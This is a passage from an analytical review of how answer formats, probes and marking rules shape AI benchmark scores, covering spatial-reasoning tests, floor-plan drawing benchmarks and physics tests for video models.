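*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,400 questions about real photographs, in both multiple-choice and open-answer formats. Another language model marked the open answers and agreed with the majority of human markers 88% of the time. The table gives some of the scores in per cent, with k calculated from the multiple-choice score.

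| Who answered | Multiple choice | k | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9 | 39.9 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3 | 39.1 | 40.9 |
| o4-mini | 53.2 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| SpaceOm (specialised for spatial questions) | 41.4 | 21.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.5 | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| People | 87.6 | 83.4 | 64.9 |

The models' scores fell by 23 points on average, and people's scores fell by almost the same amount. People presumably understood the photographs equally well in both formats, so much of the shared fall probably comes from a harder task or stricter marking. A sensible open answer can differ from the reference answer, which may be why people's scores fell far more than the loss of lucky guesses can explain.

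The order of the models also changed. InternVL3.5-72B led on multiple choice but ranked only about halfway down on open answers. Guessing explains the whole drop for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, but InternVL3.5-72B scored 16.5 points below its k. It may rely more on elimination and near misses, or it may phrase its answers in ways the marking model often rejects. Across all 27 models, the two rankings still agree fairly well (rank correlation of about 0.8).

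Llama-3.2-11B shows the opposite effect. It came last on multiple choice but beat ten models on open answers, and it produced more than twice as many correct answers as its k would suggest. It probably has trouble replying with just an option number, as the multiple-choice test requires. Wasi and colleagues left three other models out of that test because the models too often refused to answer.

Training can also raise scores in one format without raising them in the other. After training on about 560 of the questions, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 11.0 points on multiple choice but only 1.1 on open answers. On questions about size and scale, it gained 17.1 points on multiple choice and lost 4.0 on open answers. Better spatial knowledge should have raised both scores, so the model seems to have learned mostly how to choose among options. However, the starting scores of 25.6 and 34.4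 are very different from the same model's 41.4 and 12.9 in the main test, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

The second comparison uses a single task. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) showed models a stack of cubes from two or three sides and asked how many cubes there were. Five models answered 120 such questions, first by choosing from four options and then by filling in a number.

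| Model | Multiple choice | k | Number filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.7 | 22.2 | 20.8 |
| o1 | 40.8 | 21.1 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 21.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.7 | 15.6 | 5.8 |

No model overtook another on average, so these results mostly show that filling in the number is harder than multiple choice. But o1 and GPT-4o, which tied on multiple choice, are more than 9 points apart on filling in the number. At the middle level of difficulty, the two Qwen models both chose the right option for 20 of the 40 questions, but the larger model filled in 13 correct numbers and the smaller one only 1. The models' order also changes elsewhere within the three levels, but with 40 questions per level, many of these changes could be due to chance.

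Wang and colleagues suggest that the options act as clues and give models a chance to correct their errors. A model that counts 13 cubes but is offered only 12 and 18 can count again or settle for 12. Wang and colleagues still defend multiple choice as their benchmark's main format, because people often estimate in spatial tasks and requiring an exact number penalises small deviations even when the reasoning is sound. For many tasks, such as choosing the picture that shows a rotated object, the answer is also an image, which the models can't easily produce. Direct comparisons of the two formats are therefore mostly limited to tasks with short answers, such as counting.

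An October 2026 study of 3D reasoning shows how easily comparisons across answer formats can go wrong. The study gave twelve models two views of each of 100 objects, built from 10 to 15 cubes, and asked how many cubes each object contained. Accuracy was on average 39 percentage points higher when the models chose from five options than when they answered with an integer.

| Model | Integer | Five options | Five options, no image |
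|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.8 | 91.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 35.0 | 78.0 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 22.2 | 80.0 | 86.8 |

Qwen3.5-27B scored 91.8 with five options, but would have scored about 52 if it had picked at random whenever it couldn't work out the number. Near misses may account for some of the difference, but the options were in order of size and the correct one was always third. Gemma4-31B scored 100 without the images by always choosing the third option. GLM-4.6V-Flash overtakes Gemma4-31B when the options appear, but this is weak evidence of how either model represents the objects, because a model can use the answer's position as a shortcut. Shuffling the options wouldn't fully remove the shortcut, because a model could still choose the middle value if two wrong numbers are always smaller than the right one and two are always larger.

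The same study also asked models to say how many cubes of each colour an object contained, either in one long answer or in twelve separate answers, one per colour. For colours that were present, they gave the exact number 32.5% of the time in the long answer and 33.2% in the separate ones, so the length of the required answer wasn't the main problem.

### Text or picture

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* introduces the SPACE benchmark, which presents the same spatial layouts as text and as images. If a model does better with text, it may reason well about space but have trouble getting the layout from an image. If it does badly with both, its problem probably isn't limited to vision.

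But no text version is neutral, because its author has to choose a representation. A text about the small flat could use any of the four forms from the introduction, and each would make different questions easy. Even a plan drawn with letters, which keeps the whole layout, differs from a picture because a language model reads it line by line, so two squares that touch vertically can be far apart in the text. The text also names the objects, which a model has to recognise in a picture. A gap between text and picture scores can therefore come from the chosen form as well as from how well the model processes images.

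The study of coloured cubes compares the two formats directly. It first trained Qwen3.5-27B to count the cubes of each colour, then asked it which colours were the most common. The trained model answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. For objects that it had counted perfectly, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. The model could clearly compare the counts and could produce them from the images, but it usually failed to do both in one answer. In Simon's terms, extracting the answer takes much less computation from the counts than from the images. Because the comparison covers only one model, it can't show whether the two formats would rank models differently.

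*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses only text. Its 19,591 questions describe a person who turns on the spot, always by a multiple of 90 degrees, and say what the person sees after each turn except the last. For example, a person sees a plant, turns right by 90 degrees, sees a bin and turns left by 90 degrees. The model has to say what the person sees now (the plant), or "unknown" if the person hasn't faced that way before. People got every question right.

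Models trained on both images and text usually did better on this text-only test than related models trained only on text. For instance, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 41.0. Yang and colleagues conclude that visual training helps with spatial questions in text, and they report that Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same after rewriting 17 kinds of visual task as text. In one pair from Yang and colleagues' results, however, the text-only model did clearly better, with 72.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 59.8 for its visual counterpart. Because the test has no picture version of the questions, it also can't show whether the models would rank in the same order on images.

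The test does allow a matched comparison between answering at once and reasoning in writing first. Gemini 3 Flash led Qwen3-VL-32B by 75.9 to 70.0 when both answered at once, but trailed it by 86.3 to 96.6 when both could reason first. With nearly 20,000 questions, this reversal is very unlikely to be chance. The questions contain the same information either way, but writing out the steps lets a model perform more operations to extract the answer. Requiring an immediate answer therefore lowers the scores of models that need those steps.

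Reasoning didn't help every model. It raised Qwen3-32B's score from 50.0 to 81.3 on two-turn questions but lowered it from 56.2 to 39.3 on five-turn questions. The 1,024-token limit on reasoning may have been too tight for the longer questions. Step-by-step prompting also lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average on VSI-Bench, and Yang and colleagues see this contrast as a sign that spatial reasoning from text differs inherently from spatial reasoning from vision. But the two tests use different questions and mostly different models, so the contrast could have many other causes.

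A smaller test of the same kind changes the arrangement of the pictures. In *Spatial-DISE*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) usually combine a question and its picture options into one large image. To check whether this layout confuses models, they also gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the pictures separately. It scored 26.1% with the combined image and 24.9% with separate ones, while random guessing scores 24.8%. They concluded that the difficulty lies in the spatial reasoning, but a model that can't do the reasoning would score near chance in both layouts even if the combined image were also hard to read. A better test would use one or more models that score well above chance.

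### Reading the encoder or asking the model

A vision-language model passes an image through an encoder and then a language model, which generates the answer. Researchers can therefore compare what a probe decodes from the encoder with that answer. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision (2025)* cites earlier research suggesting that failures to recognise basic shapes or do simple visual arithmetic may arise in the language model, even when the encoder's representation is adequate.

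The study of coloured cubes found a large gap of this kind. The task was to count the cubes of each colour in an object. Probes trained on 800 other objects got every count right for 61.7% of the test objects when given activations from Qwen3.5-27B's encoder, and for 65.0% when given the activations that reach the language model. The model's own answers had every count right for only 3.0%. For Gemma4-31B, the encoder probe got every count right for 44.7% of objects and the model for 4.0%.

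However, the probe was trained on 800 examples of this exact task, while the model was trained on none. When the researchers trained only the language-model part of Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples, its score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%, slightly above the probe's. The counts were therefore already available to the language model, and it could learn to report them. Much of the original gap may come from the probe's training rather than from any advantage of probes over verbal answers.

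The probe's design also mattered. Probes that averaged the activations over the image and were trained on at most 100 objects were right for no more than 3.5% of objects with any encoder. A probe that could focus on selected parts of the image improved steadily with more data. On the activations that reach Qwen's language model, it scored 28.0% after 200 training objects, 49.7% after 400 and 65.0% after 800. Without these later results, the averaging probes' low scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the encoders don't contain the counts.

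Qwen3.5-27B scores higher than Gemma4-31B on the encoder probe but one point lower on the answers, where both models are close to zero, so this reversal is no evidence of format bias. Comparing models of different sizes is more informative. When asked how many colours an object has, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was 39.2 points more accurate than the smallest one, but probes for simple quantities like this scored about the same on the encoders of all the models. This difference between probes and answers may not be a bias in either format, because the probe tests only the encoder and the answer tests the whole system.

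The study of viewpoint rotation had no image encoder to probe, so Yang and colleagues probed the layers of the language models. Linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 48.7% of the questions correctly. The probes may only have detected words in the text, as with the sentences about a cup and a table. The direction the person finally faces is a better target, because the model has to work it out. Probes identified this direction less accurately, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B their accuracy rose up to about layer 20 and fell in the last eight layers.

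To find out what happens in those last layers, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from a version of the question with the last turn reversed. A few heads had most of the effect on the answer. One attended to all the possible answers in the text, and others attended to the one the model then gave. They conclude that the model often works out the direction but fails to connect it with the object seen there. Training only 32 heads raised the score from 48.7% to 78.7%, which fits this explanation, although the training could also have taught those heads something new.

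Another head attended strongly to the word "unknown". When the researchers disabled this head, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 65.8% to 40.7%. Some wrong answers may therefore come from a bias towards answering "unknown", which a probe for direction wouldn't detect. The probe's task is also easier than the model's, because it doesn't require remembering which object was in which direction. The two tasks would match more closely if the probe had to predict the final object, or if the model only had to say which way the person was facing.

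## Scoring the maps that models draw

A model can also answer by drawing the whole layout of a room or flat. The tester then doesn't have to choose questions and answer options, but must still decide how to compare the drawing with the true map. One test scores the distances between objects, and another scores mainly which rooms are connected by doors.

### Objects on a grid

Yang and colleagues, who made VSI-Bench, also had Gemini 1.5 Pro watch videos and place objects on a 10 by 10 grid representing the whole scene. The prompt listed the kinds of object to place, and the model gave coordinates for the centre of each object.

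Yang and colleagues scored the maps on the distances between objects instead of their positions. For every two kinds of object, they compared the distance on the model's grid with that on the true grid, using the closest pair if there were several objects of a kind. The model's distance counted as correct if it was within one grid unit of the true distance. If a sofa and a lamp are 3 units apart on the true grid, any placement 2 to 4 units apart is correct, wherever on the grid they are.

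The table gives the percentage of correct distances for Gemini and two open models. The last column shows the chance level for two single objects placed at random, calculated for a true distance in the middle of each range.

| Distance in grid units | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-Video-72B | LLaVA-Video-7B | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.1 | 64 | 59 | 50 | 15 |
| 2.1 to 3.3 | 48 | 45 | 43 | 23 |
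| 3.3 to 4.4 | 35 | 42 | 34 | 27 |
| 4.4 to 5.5 | 35 | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| 5.5 to 6.6 | 28 | 15 | 19 | 26 |
| 6.6 to 7.8 | 12 | 23 | 18 | 22 |
| 7.8 to 8.9 | 6 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 8.9 to 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model forms a series of local world models instead of a single global one. The models do place nearby objects far better than chance, and beyond about 5.5 units none of them clearly beats it. But Gemini's scores for the longest distances are below chance, which suggests a systematic error, such as drawing distant objects too close together. (The true chance level there is somewhat lower than in the table, because taking the closest pair makes long distances rarer.)

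A systematic error of this kind could make a global map look like a set of local ones. If a model draws a perfectly proportioned map at three quarters of the right size, a true distance of 4 units becomes 3, which is still marked correct, but 6 becomes 4.5, which is marked wrong. The map scores 100% up to 4 units and 0% beyond. The real scores fall more gradually, and Gemini gets over a third of even the shortest distances wrong, so scale can't be the whole explanation. Rescaling each map to its best fit before marking would show how much scale contributes. VSI-Bench's rule for numerical answers, by contrast, is stricter for short distances.

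The prompt also doesn't specify whether to stretch a room that isn't square. The small flat from the introduction is 8 metres wide and 6 metres deep. If a model stretches it to fill the grid, the centres of the kitchen and the bedroom are 5 units apart. If it keeps the proportions, with 0.8 metres to a unit, they are 3.75 units apart. The two maps hold the same information, but if one is the answer key, this distance is scored as wrong in the other.

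### Answering questions from a map

Yang and colleagues then tested whether drawing a map helps a model identify which of four objects is closest to a fifth. Gemini's accuracy rose from 46% to 56% when it drew a map first. LLaVA-Video-72B improved from 36% to 42%, while LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 40% to 32%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its poorer maps. If these tests used the benchmark's small sample, with 50 questions per task, Gemini answered only five more questions correctly, which could be chance.

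Giving Gemini the true map had a larger effect. Its accuracy was 66% with a 10 by 10 grid and 78% with a 20 by 20 grid. Even a true map isn't enough to answer every question, because the questions are about the distance between the closest points of two objects and the map shows only their centres. The grid can also be too coarse. The distances to two options may differ by little more than 15 centimetres, but in a room 8 metres long, one unit of a 10-unit grid is 80 centimetres. A finer grid didn't help when Gemini drew its own map (54%), presumably because its placement errors were larger than the grid squares.

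*ViSRA* (2026) found much less benefit from giving models the true map. On a subset of VSI-Bench, the map helped little on most types of task. In one example, the model answered correctly from the video alone but incorrectly when it also had the map. The two results may be compatible, because a grid of object centres is best suited to comparing distances. It doesn't show how long a sofa is or which object appeared first in the video, and without a scale it can't give a distance in metres.

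Newer systems use richer maps. *Map2Thought* (2026) builds a map in metres and reports particularly good results on absolute distance and room size, where it says grid maps typically do poorly. *Cog3DMap* (2026) gives each location in a 3D map its own token and does particularly well on absolute distance, relative direction and order of appearance. Both systems also differ from their competitors in training and other components, so their scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from the map.

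A more controlled comparison comes from Zhang, Cao and Zhong (2026), in *CoCoSI*, who kept the 10 by 10 grid and didn't train the models further. Their method works in four steps:

1. A summary agent looks over the whole video, picks objects that appear throughout it and places them on a shared map.
2. Other agents each watch one segment and draw a local map of the same objects. The summary agent uses these objects to work out how to turn and place each local map on the shared one.
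3. The local agents propose additions and corrections for the objects relevant to the question. If two agents disagree, they compare their observations before the summary agent changes the map.
4. A final agent answers from the finished map and the video.

On 500 VSI-Bench questions, this raised the score from 44.9 to 49.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 39.7 to 43.0 with GPT-5-mini and from 36.6 to 41.1 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The single models in this comparison also drew maps, so the gain comes from how the agents build the map or from the extra computation, rather than from having a map. The Gemini version scored 46.0 when local maps were not aligned, which fits the idea that models have trouble joining local maps together. However, removing the step-by-step map updates lowered the score further, to 45.2.

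### Floor plans from photographs

In these experiments the map is mostly an aid to answering questions, whereas in Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* the map is the answer. An AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of a flat and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, their relative sizes and the connections between them. It does this for 50 flats in turn and can keep notes from one flat to the next.

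*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, in which a program reads each plan. Walls must be black lines, doors green lines, and each room must have a red dot in the middle. The program fills outward from each dot until it reaches a wall or door, which gives the room's area. It then searches the walls for green pixels to find the doors. A model that represents the layout correctly but draws it in another style loses marks. One image generator kept adding furniture and windows, so the program couldn't score its plans properly. Petersson and colleagues accept this drawback because the fixed format makes marking reliable.

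Both versions combine the same six sub-scores:

| Sub-score | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of connections | 50% | Which rooms have a door between them |
| Degree similarity | 20% | How many doors each room has |
| Density | 10% | Connections as a share of all possible pairs of rooms |
| Room count | 10% | Number of rooms |
| Door count | 5% | Number of doors |
| Door orientation | 5% | Shares of horizontal and vertical doors |

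The overlap is the number of connections that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose a flat has a living room, a bedroom, a kitchen and a bathroom, each with a door to the hall. A model draws the first three doors correctly but connects the bathroom to the bedroom. Three connections appear in both plans and five appear in at least one, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.60.

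The model's other sub-scores are higher. Degree similarity is 0.875 if it is an ordinary correlation. Density is right because the numbers of rooms and doors are right, and we can assume orientation is right too. The total is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.875 + 0.30 = 0.775.

Andon Labs then rescales the scores so that a random baseline becomes 0 and a perfect plan stays at 1. In the first version, this baseline came from models that drew typical floor plans without seeing any photographs, so it is a blind score rather than a random one. If the baseline were 0.5, the plan with one wrong door would score 0.55 after rescaling.

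### How room sizes enter the score

None of the six sub-scores measures size, although the task asks for relative sizes. Suppose the living room, bedroom, kitchen, hall and bathroom have areas of 24, 15, 12, 8 and 5 square metres. A model that draws them as 40, 8, 7, 5 and 4 square metres still gets a perfect score if every door is right.

Room size affects the score indirectly, at least in the first version. The program doesn't identify rooms by name, so it numbers them from largest to smallest and compares the doors by these numbers. The hall is room 4, and the true connections are 4–1, 4–2, 4–3 and 4–5. If a model draws every door correctly but makes the hall slightly larger than the kitchen, the hall becomes room 3 and the connections become 3–1, 3–2, 3–4 and 3–5. Only the connection between rooms 3 and 4 appears in both lists, so the overlap is 1/7.

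| Drawn plan | Overlap | Total before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| One door wrong, sizes right | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Doors right, sizes wrong but in the right order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doors right, kitchen larger than bedroom | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doors right, hall larger than kitchen | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The last total counts a negative correlation for degree similarity as 0. Making the kitchen larger than the bedroom does not lower the score, because each room has a single door to the hall. The penalty therefore depends on where the doors are, not on how large the size error is.

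Petersson and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in ordering the rooms by size lead to extra penalties for connections. They first tried having language models read the plans, which would have let the rooms keep their names, but the models often reported doors between rooms that only shared a wall.

### A tie with the human baseline

In September 2025, most models scored no higher on the first version than the plans drawn without photographs. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the second version with 0.586, equal to the human baseline. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.497.

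This is good evidence that the best models can now work out much of a flat's layout from photographs. All the models that Andon Labs tested for the launch in May 2026 scored about 90% on the number of rooms, so their scores differed mainly on the overlap of connections.

Gemini's maps could still be worse than people's, even though the scores tied. In the first version, every human plan had the right connections, and people lost points for sometimes getting the size order wrong. Petersson and colleagues suspect that another scoring method would make the human lead much larger. If the 0.586 for people came about the same way, Gemini could have reached the same score with better size orders and more wrong connections. The human plans would then be better for finding a room.

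The human baseline also comes from only 12 flats, while the models drew all 50. It would be fairer to compare scores on the same 12 flats and to report wrong doors and wrong size order separately.

### Distances against connections

The two marking rules can rank the same drawings in opposite orders. The next table applies both rules to the small flat from the introduction, where doors join the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the study and the study to the bedroom. It treats one metre as one grid unit, measures distances between room centres, and matches rooms by name because they are all the same size.

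| Drawing | Distances within one unit | Overlap of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms in the right places, but the bedroom's door leads to the kitchen | 6 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Four rooms in a row, with the right doors | 3 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Mirror image of the flat | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

In the row, the kitchen and the bedroom are 12 metres apart instead of 3, but the connections are all correct. The grid test favours metric representations, and the flat's coordinates would get full marks on it even without the doors. Blueprint-Bench favours topological representations, because a door graph contains everything needed for the first five sub-scores if the program can match the rooms. A system that holds only the graph still has to invent a shape for each room to draw it, though. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page confirms that the marking does not measure how well the two images overlap.

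Petersson and colleagues tried a metric rule. They sampled points along the walls of both plans and measured the average distance from each point to the nearest one in the other plan. They found that this penalised small mistakes harshly and unpredictably. A single misplaced wall can shift every room beyond it, so a model may lose marks all over the plan for one wrong length.

Neither test penalises a plan for being rotated or mirrored. Distances between objects don't change when someone turns or flips a map, and Andon Labs matches plans under all eight combinations of quarter turns and reflections. Ignoring rotation removes a format bias, since photographs of rooms rarely show which way is north and any choice of "up" is equally good. Ignoring reflection is harder to justify, because the photographs do show whether a door is on the left or the right, and anyone who followed a mirrored plan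 would turn the wrong way at every corner. A model that consistently swaps left and right can get full marks on both tests, though it would fail VSI-Bench's questions about relative direction.

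## Scoring physical knowledge in video models

A world model must cover how things change, as well as how a place is laid out at one moment. The orbital network learned about motion from lists of coordinates, whereas video models learn from footage, which also shows objects colliding, spilling and disappearing behind each other. Researchers score video models' knowledge of physics by measuring their prediction error on impossible events, grading the videos they generate, or probing their activations.

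### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists show infants a possible and an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measure how long they look at each. Longer looking suggests that the event violated an expectation. Researchers can run the same violation-of-expectation test on a network by using its prediction error as a measure of surprise.

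Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learned to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA doesn't predict pixels. Its encoder turns a video into abstract features, and its predictor estimates the features of the missing part. The test moves a short window along a video and computes the surprise at each step t:

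S_t = ‖p(f(context)) − g(future)‖₁

Here f encodes the frames the network has seen, p predicts the features of the next frames, g gives their actual features, and ‖…‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In a pair of matched videos, the one with the higher average surprise counts as impossible. For single videos, the maximum surprise works better, because a complicated scene can raise the average even if nothing impossible happens. In tests with vanishing objects, the average surprise was 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, while the maximum was 0.61 and 0.58 respectively.

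The same formula works for VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, if g gives the actual pixel values, adjusted for brightness and contrast. Language models that accept video don't produce this prediction error, so Garrido and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics.

V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where chance is 50%. IntPhys uses simple computer-generated scenes, GRASP is also simulated, and InfLevel-lab uses real footage. The other three models scored only slightly above untrained networks.

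These scores can depend on how a model handles unpredictable detail as well as on what it knows about physics. Suppose a pixel predictor and a feature predictor both expect the ball to come out from behind the screen, and each one's error rises by 2 units when it doesn't. If the lighting differs between the two recordings, this might shift the pixel predictor's error by anything from −5 to +5 units, and the feature predictor's by at most 1 in either direction. If all shifts are equally likely, the feature predictor gets every pair right and the pixel predictor only 70%, although both expected the ball. The format therefore favours systems that discard unpredictable detail. Lighting varies within the pairs in InfLevel-lab, but the pairs in IntPhys match pixel for pixel, so this can't explain VideoMAEv2's low score there.

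A language model must also compare two videos and choose one. Gemini did not choose in 10% to 15% of cases, for example replying that both videos were plausible, and these replies counted as errors. A model that did this 12% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would score 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. Qwen2-VL always chose, but it often gave each video a probability of about 0.5, so the wording of its answers was not its only problem.

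### From IntPhys to IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,416 realistic videos made in a game engine. The scenes come in sets of four. In one set, a ball either bounces back or rolls straight on, with or without a brick in its path. Bouncing back is possible only when the brick is there, and rolling on only when it isn't, so a model can't score well just by favouring one kind of motion. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

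| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed pixels | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Words | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 |

Cosmos-4B, a video generator that Bordes and colleagues class as a pixel predictor, did almost as well on IntPhys as V-JEPA 2. This result weakens the case that prediction must take place in abstract features, so VideoMAEv2's failure may be specific to that model.

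Most of the IntPhys 2 scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. For most models, the reported score is the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. The predictive models' scores are consistent with a test of 506 pairs (57.5% is 291 of 506), and the best of twelve independent rounds of guessing on a test that size would average 53.6%. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 score at that level, while V-JEPA 2 scores clearly higher. The language models and people judged single videos rather than pairs, which is harder, so the table understates their performance relative to the predictive models.

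Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory caused V-JEPA's fall from 98% to near chance. The moving cameras don't seem to be the cause, because V-JEPA did no better in scenes with a fixed camera. But it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, and objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. Once an object has dropped out of that window, its absence can't raise the model's prediction error, even if the model has learned that hidden objects persist. A smaller V-JEPA showed a similar contrast on gravity tests. It scored 74.9% on those in GRASP, compared with 55.3% for untrained networks, but showed no significant advantage on those in InfLevel-lab, where a model must remember an earlier clip that introduces the objects.

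The answer format mattered for language models too. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better answering "yes" or "no" than answering 1 or 0, and Qwen2.5-VL couldn't follow the instruction to give a digit.

A high surprise score may also require less knowledge of physics than it seems to. V-JEPA is best at detecting objects that vanish, jump or change shape, and a system that only predicted smooth changes in the picture might detect many of these too. Smoothness is less likely to explain its score of 98.1% on whether unsupported objects fall, but untrained networks scored 58.4% on the same test, which suggests some visual shortcut. None of these pairs tests whether a ball falls at the right speed.

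### Comparing generated video with a recording

Unlike V-JEPA, video generators can show their predictions as video, which researchers can score. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a set of eight-second recordings of 66 real experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives the first three seconds of a recording, or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a text description, and generates the remaining five seconds.

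A program marks every pixel in the real and generated videos whose brightness changes by more than a threshold, then divides the area marked in both videos by the area marked in either. One version of this measure uses where anything moved at any time, a second uses where it moved in each frame, and a third uses where and how much it moved. A fourth measure is the average squared difference between the two videos' pixel values. The team filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100 means that a generated video matches the first take as well as the second take does.

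The same mistake can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a real ball crosses ten squares in ten frames, one square per frame, and a generated ball follows the same path at the same speed but starts one frame late. It reaches nine of the ten squares, so the overlap in location is 0.90. But the two balls are never in the same square at the same time, so the frame-by-frame overlap is 0, even though the generated ball's path and speed are right.

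Motamed and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge realism. They gave it a real and a generated video of the same experiment and asked it to pick out the generated one, so 50% accuracy means it couldn't tell them apart.

| Generator | Judge picks out the generated video | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 55.6% | 10.0 |
| Runway Gen 3 | 74.8% | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 77.3% | 29.5 |
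| Lumiere, given several frames | 86.9% | 23.0 |

Sora made the most realistic videos but had the lowest physics score of the eight model versions tested. In one of Runway's videos, every frame looks real, but the sequence is physically impossible. A burning match touches water, and a candle appears from nowhere, positioned for the match to light it.

Sora's low score is weaker evidence of bad physics, because the model often cut to another view. A cut or a camera movement changes pixels all over the picture, and Motamed and colleagues expected Sora's score to rise substantially if it kept the camera still. Sora also received only one frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. VideoPoet's score fell from 29.5 to 20.3 when it too was limited to one frame.

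### The same models after an audit

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) rewrote unclear prompts, described the fixed camera in more detail, changed how the measures are combined, and removed irrelevant movement from the reference videos, such as that of the tools that released falling objects. One old prompt omitted the speed of a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck, so a generated video in which the ball stopped short was a reasonable answer.

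| Generator | Original test | New prompts only | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 26.5 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. The new prompts caused most of the reordering. They alone doubled Sora 2's score, largely because the camera moved less. Its original score therefore reflected its response to a filming instruction as well as its physics. Wan 2.2 lost the most when the irrelevant movement was removed, which suggests that some of its lead came from matching that movement.

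In an earlier run in October 2025, with the original prompts and scoring, Sora 2 scored 42.8, which would have put it first. By December it scored 13.5. The cause of the drop is unknown, but a change in the online service could explain it, so a score for a commercial generator may apply only to the date of the test.

Comparison with a recording also favours systems that produce the filmed outcome. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can still penalise a different but physically plausible continuation. The second take corrects for ordinary variation between repeats, but it can't cover every way a stack of objects might fall.

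The highest score listed for the original benchmark is 62.6, from a method that uses V-JEPA 2 to steer a video generator during generation. If the method leaves the generator unchanged, the generator must be able to produce better physics than its usual output shows, so scoring one ordinary sample would understate what it can do.

### Measuring quantities in the video

Generated videos can also be scored against a law of physics instead of a recording. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight video generators 40 tasks, each with a first frame and a prompt, and collected 1,280 videos. Tracking programs measure positions, angles and times, and the scoring uses ratios that don't depend on the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels,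 and a dropped ball should fall four times as far in twice the time.

Most measures turn an error e into a score of 1/(1 + |e|/a), where a sets the tolerance. In a task about pendulums of different lengths, a is 0.20, so a ratio that is 20% off scores 0.5. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, also rates each video's consistency C from 0 to 100, based on whether objects persist and the picture stays continuous. The total is 0.15·C + 0.85·P, where P is the physics score and counts only if C is at least 80.

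This threshold can give a low score to a video with correct physics. A video with perfect physics gets 97 points if its consistency is 80, but fewer than 12 if its consistency is 79. A generator that represents a pendulum's motion correctly but lets the pendulum's colour flicker could lose almost all its points.

Free fall shows the opposite problem, with balls that looked continuous but fell wrongly. Every video passed the consistency threshold, yet the average total was 26.61, which implies an average physics score of about 14 to 17. The overall averages ranged from 18.81 for CogVideoX1.5 to 57.76 for Seedance 2.5, and no generator was best at everything. All eight scored above 93 on liquid levels in connected vessels but got a physics score of zero on melting ice that contains a stone.

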